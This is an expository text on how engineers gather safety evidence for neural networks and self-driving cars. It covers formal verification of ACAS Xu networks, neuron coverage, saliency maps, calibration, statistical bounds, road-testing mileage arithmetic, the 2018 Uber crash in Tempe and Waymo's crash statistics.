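Engineers test ordinary safety-critical software, but they also read the code, analyse it with tools, and measure how much of it the tests have run. Similar evidence from a trained network would be valuable because it would depend less on which images someone happened to collect.

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether a trained model could itself supply evidence of safety. Borg and colleagues considered source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing inapplicable to neural networks, which may have hundreds of millions of weights. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues agreed that people cannot reason about a large network by hand, but showed that a program could sometimes do it for them. The subject was still new in 2019, when *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* was, by its own account,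 the first survey of methods for obtaining assurance evidence for learned components. Researchers were discussing four kinds of evidence: formal proofs, measures of test coverage, explanations and uncertainty estimates.

### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every permitted input, including inputs that nobody has tested. A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, and the property holds if the verifier can show that none exists.

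Reluplex does this for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Each unit is therefore either active or inactive, and once its state is known, linear equations describe what it does. The simplex method, a standard procedure, can solve those equations.

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

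h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer claims that y stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Neither unit can exceed 1, but this only proves that y can't exceed 2. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and y = x. If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the claim is true for every x in the range. Testing a million values of x would also have found no violation, but it could not have ruled one out between the tested values.

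Two units have four combinations of states, and here one split settled both. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex puts off splitting for as long as it can. It first solves the linear equations, temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a unit only after five repairs have failed to settle it. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), this often lets the solver disregard many of the ReLUs, which cause most of the difficulty. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others. But they also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

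### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to choose its advice, but 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes could replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

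Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot show that no bad advice exists between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and looked for violations. These are some of the results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never advises "clear of conflict" in certain cases with the intruder directly ahead (two properties) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
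| Scores "clear of conflict" below a fixed threshold (lower is better) if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| Never scores "clear of conflict" as the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| After advising a weak left turn, repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation is large | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

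The last violation was a real fault. The network's output differed from the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations in the row above were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the property was stricter than it needed to be. A verifier can find where a network violates a written property, but someone still has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

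Reluplex solved all eight simple properties in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three within the limit of four hours per property.

These proofs do not establish that an aircraft is safe, for two reasons. First, Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Second, the proofs cover only the network's advice. Showing that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision would take a further proof about how both aircraft move, which the group left for later work.

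### Why an image is harder than five numbers

Each input to ACAS Xu has a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles, but no range of pixel values corresponds to "a pedestrian is crossing". Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had raised this kind of problem in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a research agenda that treats formal specification and environment modelling as separate challenges.

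Researchers who verify image networks mostly prove local robustness, which is easier to write down. A network is locally robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same answer whenever each value of x changes by at most δ. Such a proof rules out adversarial examples in that region. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for local robustness at five points. At the first point, they found an adversarial example for δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists for δ = 0.025. Larger regions took much longer to verify. At the fifth point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

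The method by Huang and colleagues, which Burton's group had considered as evidence, replaces the region around an image with a finite set of points, checks them all, and repeats this layer by layer. Katz and colleagues objected that finding no errors at these points rules out errors in the region only if the points properly represent the infinitely many inputs in it. Reluplex doesn't need this assumption, but it could only handle networks much smaller than those used in camera systems.

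Local robustness also does not establish safety. A detector that misses a person in the original photograph may be locally robust because it misses that person in every similar photograph too. As Burton's group had noted, the result covers only images close to the chosen one. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version that applies to all inputs, but checking it requires analysing two copies of the network side by side, and they managed this only for small networks.

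### What verifiers can do in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that tried to prove or refute properties of other people's networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Like most of the best tools, it calculates bounds on what each layer can output and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose, as in the small example above. It runs these calculations in large batches on graphics processors. The competition still uses the ACAS Xu properties, some of which originally took days to check, but now limits each check to 116 seconds.

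The networks have also grown, from about 13,000 parameters in each ACAS Xu network to 138 million in the largest network in the competition, an image classifier. One set of tasks uses a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO. The property to be verified is that, however the image changes within set limits, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This is close to what a pedestrian detector needs, though the images are only 52 pixels wide.

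Participants propose the tasks and choose time limits that make the competition practical, so the 94% does not mean that a car maker could verify 94% of what it needs. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, solved 46% of the tasks. In other sets, the proposers had removed the easy cases, so the 94% could be either too high or too low as an estimate for a car maker.

Results for networks trained to be easy to verify give a better idea of the cost. Kaulen contributed six of these to the competition, three of which appear below. The second column gives the largest change allowed to each colour value in the image, on a scale of 255:

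| Image collection | Allowed change | Correct on the original image | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 2 | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41% | 28% |

These are some of the best results available for small photographs, and the allowed changes are slight. Raising the allowed change from 2 to 8 lowers ordinary accuracy by 27 percentage points. A car maker that accepted such a loss would have a detector that resists small changes but misses far more people.

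Some tasks describe changes in the world instead of changes to pixels. One set covers a camera that moves or turns slightly indoors, but these movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, much smaller than the shaking of a camera on a moving car. Another set joins the network under test to a generator, a second network that produces pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The property to prove is that the estimated distance matches the chosen one. An engineer can write this property with five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. This is the most promising way around the specification problem, but the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and the generator's training set has gaps of its own.

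Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues found that the winner gave one result that was incorrect or lacked a counterexample, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. They found none for the runner-up, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Some counterexamples lie so close to the limit that doing the arithmetic in a different order changes the verdict. A proof about a network on one computer may therefore not hold exactly for the same network on a car's chip. Burton and colleagues' goal G5 was meant to cover this difference. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check, so that an assessor would not have to trust the verifier.

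### Counting the neurons that a test activates

Neuron coverage, which Salay and Czarnecki suggested as a substitute for code coverage, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5:

| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult by day | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
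| Cyclist at dusk | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The first image activates two neurons, for 50% coverage, and the second raises it to 75%. The tester now looks for an image that activates neuron 4. Two tools automated this search. DeepXplore (2017) altered images to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. DeepTest (2018) blurred or rotated road images, or added rain to them, and checked that the steering angle stayed about the same. With both checks, a computer can find likely errors without a person labelling every new image. But comparing networks misses a mistake that all of them make, and redundant detectors have the same weakness.

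Finding errors this way is useful even if coverage is not a meaningful measure. Coverage matters for a safety case only if a high figure makes undiscovered faults less likely, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. One more image could bring coverage in the example to 100%, but the three images would show at most three of the 16 possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a fault may appear only in one of the others. Reluplex has to rule out faults in every combination that the inputs allow, so its answer is stronger evidence but takes much longer to compute.

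Neuron coverage can also differ between networks that behave identically. The verification competition includes networks that a tool called Relusplitter has rewritten to give the same outputs with different neurons, and the same tests could produce different coverage on the original and rewritten versions. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, questioned whether raising coverage helps testers find faults at all. A developer could use neuron coverage to get ideas for tests, but should not offer 100% coverage as evidence that testing is complete.

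### Maps of what influenced the answer

Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to find out why each test passed, and a saliency map is one way to try. The simplest kind measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and shows the most influential pixels in bright colours. If the network detected a pedestrian but the bright area was on the pavement, it might have passed the test for the wrong reason.

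A saliency map can explain a network only if it depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroys everything it has learned. A map that explains the network should then look quite different. For some methods the map stayed much the same, so it was showing outlines in the picture that would appear with almost any network.

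A method that passes the test still explains only one image at a time. Suppose a detector relies on the pavement in 1 image out of 500. A reviewer who examines 100 maps has only about an 18% chance of seeing such a case. A map can give a developer good reason to distrust a detector, but a hundred reassuring maps are weak evidence about how the detector handles images the reviewer hasn't examined.

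### Does 90% confidence mean 90% correct?

Most networks attach a confidence to each answer. A model is calibrated if the confidence matches how often it is right, so that, of all the objects it calls pedestrians with 90% confidence, 90% really are pedestrians. Developers check this by sorting test results into groups. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians:

| Average confidence | Detections | Correct | Gap |
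|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 558 (93%) | 2 points |
| 75% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 5 points |
| 55% | 100 | 45 (45%) | 10 points |

The calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of detections, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7 percentage points. This detector is slightly overconfident throughout, and a developer could correct this by lowering its confidences.

Good calibration alone is weak evidence of safety. A detector that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but the car cannot use those scores to identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. The calibration check also covers only the objects the detector reports, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed.

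The correction is also reliable only for data similar to what the developer used to make it. In snow, detections with 95% confidence might be right only 70% of the time, and the original table would not show this. Rabanser and Papernot's classifiers became overconfident under distributional shift in a similar way.

Shafaei, Kugele and Osman (2018), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguished epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, as when a distant figure is too blurred for anyone to identify. A single confidence figure can mix the two together. They expected no single technique to deal with both, and proposed four checks for the software that plans a car's manoeuvres:

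- A statistical model of the training data flags unusual inputs, such as a narrow two-way road when the car trained on roads with four wide lanes.
- Written rules, stored in a form that a computer can apply, check the network's inputs and outputs. One rule might be to overtake only on the permitted side.
- A second learning program explores dangerous manoeuvres in simulation and lists the situations that ended badly. The car compares each new situation with the list.
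- The network trains on bad outcomes as well as good ones, so that it can predict that a manoeuvre will end in a crash or off the road.

If any check fails, the car slows down, stops or hands control to the driver. Shafaei and colleagues did not test these checks, and the first relies on unfamiliarity, which Heng and Soh later found to be a poor predictor of errors. All four are meant to protect a moving car from a network that may be wrong. They could make the car safer without giving an assessor evidence of how good the network is.

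Rueß and Burton wanted the model to pass its uncertainty to the rest of the car. An emergency brake, for example, would receive a confidence for each object's existence, class, position and movement. Engineers would then set the tolerances of the other components to match. This only works if the confidences are right, so calibration under changing conditions becomes a requirement for the whole car.

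### From a test score to a guarantee for the car

Learning theory offers another kind of statement about a trained model. Take a network that the developer has finished training, and test it on m independent cases drawn from the conditions of use. For a yes/no error such as missing a pedestrian, a standard result is that, with 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2m)

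If the detector misses 50 people in 10,000 approaches, its measured miss rate is 0.5%. Adding the second term, 1.2%, gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on the true rate. Other formulas give tighter bounds when errors are rare, but they also require independent cases from the right distribution. The guarantee applies to any network, however opaque, because it doesn't depend on the network's internals.

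An upper limit of 1.7% sounds far too high for a car. In *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, Fränzle proposed combining such guarantees with the car's functional architecture and with facts about the physical world, such as how objects can move. Traditional safety mechanisms would then let the car drive more safely than its perception alone would allow. *Perspectives on the Validation and Verification of Machine Learning Systems* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2018) took a similar approach to validating automated vehicles.

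Suppose someone steps in front of the car once in 1,000 hours. A miss rate of 1.7% per approach then leads to a dangerous miss about once in 58,000 hours. If the target is once in 10 million hours, the rest of the car, such as a radar that brakes for any obstacle, must avoid hitting at least 99.4% of the people the detector misses. Engineers can set this requirement for the radar without looking inside the network.

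But the radar has to work in the situations where the camera failed, and the test produced only 50 of them. Even if the radar succeeded in all 50, its true failure rate there could be as high as 6%, ten times what the target allows. The proposal shows engineers which failure rate they need to know, but that rate is hard to measure.

### Which evidence could stand alone

A formal proof is the only evidence from inside the model that could support a safety claim by itself, and only if the claim is narrow. A good candidate is the claim that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruding aircraft is in a given region, because engineers can state it exactly and the inputs are quantities they understand. The proof would also have to cover the arithmetic of the onboard computer. Faster verifiers would not make it possible to prove that a detector finds pedestrians, because nobody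 can yet write that claim as a property of pixels. An accepted generator of street scenes would change that, but assessors would need evidence that it can produce the people and conditions cars meet, including those missing from the detector's training data.

A statistical guarantee can support a claim about average performance by itself, but it comes from test data, so the claim is only as good as the sample. Coverage, saliency maps and confidence estimates can contribute to an argument by finding faults or prompting caution. Neuron coverage would deserve more weight if detectors that scored higher before release had fewer faults afterwards. Researchers could test saliency maps by secretly training some detectors to rely on the pavement and seeing whether reviewers can use the maps to identify them. Confidence estimates would need to stay accurate in weather and places chosen by someone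 other than the developer.

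## How much can driving, monitoring and accidents show?

Cars on public roads meet people and conditions that no tester chose, so driving can expose gaps that a test set shares with the training data. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) noted that developers had presented test-driving data to the US Congress as evidence of safety. Critics replied that the worst failures are too rare to measure with any practical amount of driving. Some reliability researchers agreed that driving alone could not measure them, but argued that it could still support a safety claim when combined with evidence from engineering.

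### A billion hours

In 2016 Koopman and Wagner imagined a million cars that each drive for an hour a day, for a total of a million hours a day. If the fleet is allowed one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days, the cars must average a billion hours (1,000 × 10⁶) between such failures. Confirming that rate by driving would take at least a billion hours of testing. A hundred cars running day and night would need more than 1,100 years.

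Even a billion failure-free hours would be weak evidence, because a car that fails twice as often as permitted would have about a 14% chance of achieving them. Showing with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is below the permitted rate takes about three billion failure-free hours.

The target is also much stricter than matching human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one per 3.7 million hours at an average of 25 mph. Koopman and Wagner's target allows a catastrophic failure about 270 times less often. A developer would need far less driving, though still a great deal, to show only that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers.

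### How many miles without a death?

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated that amount. Let F be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and assume that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. A car then has a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ of driving n miles without a failure. To reject the failure rate F with confidence C, testers need enough miles that a car with that rate would have had only a 1 − C chance of passing:

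(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, the cars must drive about 275 million miles without a death (ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

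This is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If one person died during the test, the same confidence would require about 435 million miles. Other questions take much longer to answer. The RAND report edition of *Driving to Safety* gives these figures, all for 95% confidence:

| What the developer wants to do | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
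|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row is so high because precision depends on the number of events, not on the distance. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events, and at the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the third row gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, while five billion miles would give a 50% chance. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

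Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Their arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on what the developer wants to show and when. Small improvements over human drivers take the most miles to demonstrate, and a developer could demonstrate a large one sooner. The time needed also depends on the size of the fleet, which they assumed to be 100 cars. A company that already runs thousands of cars collects miles much faster, but only after deciding that the cars are safe enough to release.

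### Adding what engineers already know

The RAND calculation leaves out everything the developers knew before the test. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proposed including this knowledge through Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each possible failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Co-author Lorenzo Strigini works on software reliability, where assessors have long faced the same problem.

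Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which is more detail than anyone can justify. When the data contain few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only one limited statement. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

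Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The company wants to claim with 95% confidence that the car is no more deadly than human drivers. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is only just worse than a human driver. A much worse car would be less of a problem because road testing would soon reveal how dangerous it was.

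Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the death rate of the safer car, and p the human rate. After n miles without a death,

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safer car and needs 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. It does so at 69 million miles, which the safer car would complete without a death 99% of the time and the more dangerous car 47% of the time. The result depends heavily on the starting point:

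| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The required distance does fall from 275 million to 69 million miles, but the road test contributes little of the final confidence. A car slightly more dangerous than human drivers would pass it almost half the time. Most of the confidence comes from the 90% prior belief, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that how to justify strong enough prior beliefs was an unsolved problem. They suggested basing them on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This raises the earlier difficulty with monitors, which may need perception that nobody can verify.

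Driving also can't support a stronger claim than the one the assessor started with. In this example, no number of miles would justify saying the car is 200 times safer than human drivers.

Under this method, with the same 90% prior, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because the assessor's statement also fits a car that is as safe as physically possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative. A more detailed prior might reduce the required distance, but the assessor would have to justify the extra detail.

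### When the software changes

Both calculations assume that the car stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this condition explicit, so that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version used to drive them. Developers often retrain learned components, partly because of what they find on the road.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much credit a new version can take from an old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The further distance depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

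| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from the beginning, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict goal but has only 80% confidence that the new one is no worse than the old. To do better, the company needs direct engineering evidence about the new version, such as repeated tests on recorded data. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

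Successive miles also may not be independent, since a detector that fails in fog may fail repeatedly on the same morning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for such dependence and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

Companies have more data on disengagements, when control passes from the system to a human driver. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 of them from 51 months of Waymo's reports to California and estimated that the next would typically come after 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They considered such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety. A forecast extends the past trend, so if the latest update has made the car worse, the forecast won't change until the next failure. The number of disengagements also depends on the human drivers, so a company could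 lower it by telling them to intervene less.

### What happened in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to find causes and not to assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

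| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator in the driver's seat looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| After that | It also classifies her as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, but never predicts her path correctly or slows down for her |
| 1.2 seconds | It determines that a collision is imminent, too late for its braking system to avoid |
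| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |

The car approached at 45 mph (72 km/h) and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), having slowed only for a planned turn. It travelled roughly 105 metres after first detecting her. With the half-second reaction and braking of 6 m/s² from the earlier stopping-distance example, it would have needed about 44 metres to stop. The sensors therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software misinterpreted what they detected.

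Uber's design also ruled out automatic emergency braking once a collision was unavoidable, leaving the operator to brake. On the same assumptions, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the speed to about 45 km/h and roughly halved the energy of the collision.

Fortune (2019) reported, citing documents from the investigation, that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. This was a functional insufficiency, not a malfunction. Engineers could also have foreseen it without a billion hours of driving. The central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and signs telling people not to cross there. An engineer who examined the route could have asked what the car would do if someone crossed anyway.

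The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one and rarely checked the recordings that would have revealed inattention. It had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving.

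Tests on public roads rely on the safety driver to act as both monitor and failover controller, but nobody had shown that a person could do this reliably for hours. Better software may make this harder. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that drivers who trust a system more are probably less able to take over when they need to. A falling number of disengagements can therefore hide a growing risk. The miles from these tests also measure the car and driver together, so they do not show how the car would perform alone.

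One death is weak evidence about a test fleet's long-run fatality rate, but this one showed that several assumptions behind the test were false. Uber afterwards put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's braking system available. The NTSB recommended requiring developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and having the federal regulator evaluate them.

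### Checking assumptions in days instead of years

Koopman, Wagner and Burton all recommended monitoring cars in use. This can test a safety case quickly, because most of the assumptions in the case are about events far more common than deaths.

Suppose a safety case assumes that someone steps in front of a car once in 1,000 hours. A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day will drive 10,000 hours in ten days, so they should record about ten such events. If they record 25, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, only about one ten-day period in 20,000 would have at least 25 events. At the 1.7% miss rate from the earlier example, dangerous misses would occur about once in 24,000 hours instead of once in 58,000. The company could lower the cars' speed or avoid certain streets while it revises the argument, without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

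Monitoring can also detect warning signs inside the software. In Tempe, the system changed its classification of Herzberg within a few seconds. A company could count such changes on uneventful journeys and investigate if they happened often with pedestrians.

If the detector misses someone who steps into the road, the event is missing from the log, so the count is too low and the assumption looks safer than it is. People therefore have to review a sample of the raw recordings, or the company has to compare the detector's output with another sensor's. Monitoring also cannot test an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as the assumption that people obey signs.

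Each discovery in the field also gives the company a reason to change the software, and each change makes past miles weaker evidence about the car now on the road. Known faults should still be fixed, so a company does better to treat operation mainly as a test of how it judges safety before each release. Waymo describes using its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and then using crash rates to validate that process.

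### 271 million miles without a driver

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
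| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could make a large difference with so few crashes, but a standard 95% interval still puts the reduction between roughly 85% and 99%. The reduction is smaller for some types of crash. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the benchmark of 169.

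Peer review covers the method and an earlier part of the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), from Waymo's research programme, appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* and covers 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The figure was 92% in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles and is 95% now. The totals are cumulative, so the three figures are not independent, but if the early result had been luck, the reduction would probably have shrunk as the miles grew.

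The journalist Andrew Hawkins reported that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Several weaknesses appear in Waymo's description of its method. Human drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark does not account for time of day. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious-injury count if it cannot obtain the police report in time, which could make its record look better.

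The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so a system can beat it without being safer than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a study that Waymo describes as still under peer review. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, though the study does not separate careful drivers from careless ones.

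These objections could change the percentages, but they are unlikely to reverse the result. The difference in serious injuries would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than six times too high or Waymo's count left out many crashes. The data support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile, including serious ones, than the average human driver on ordinary streets in the five urban areas where it reports results. The comparison excludes freeways, covers cities that get little snow, and isn't evidence about other companies' cars.

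The comparison also does not establish how safe the current software is. Waymo pools all its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. At the 4 million miles a week Waymo reported in its earlier update, a version in use for six weeks would cover 24 million miles. At the average rate, it would have about 16 crashes with injuries, so a version with twice that rate would stand out. But even a version with double the usual rate of serious-injury crashes would most likely have none in six weeks. Data on minor injuries can therefore give early warning of a bad update, but only if the update affects minor and serious crashes alike.

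Deaths remain the hardest outcome to assess. Waymo's fleet has nearly reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes a car that does not change and has no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the fleet's distance. Waymo says that it has too few miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it counts them only together with serious injuries. The data therefore do not yet show that its cars cause fewer deaths, although the large reduction in serious injuries makes this likely. Waymo also reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its system in place of one of the drivers. It reports that the system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful supporting evidence,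 but they depend on how accurately Waymo simulated the crashes.

Showing that self-driving cars have a lower death rate than human drivers may take hundreds of millions of miles rather than billions. If the cars' true rate were 80% below the 2013 national average, a fleet would have about an 87% chance of having two deaths or fewer over 580 million miles. Human drivers would have about six, so that result would show with 95% confidence that the cars' rate was below the national average. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance about a year and a half after June 2026. A fair comparison would need human drivers' death rate on the streets where the cars drive, not the national average. The result would also describe the average of every software version used over those miles.
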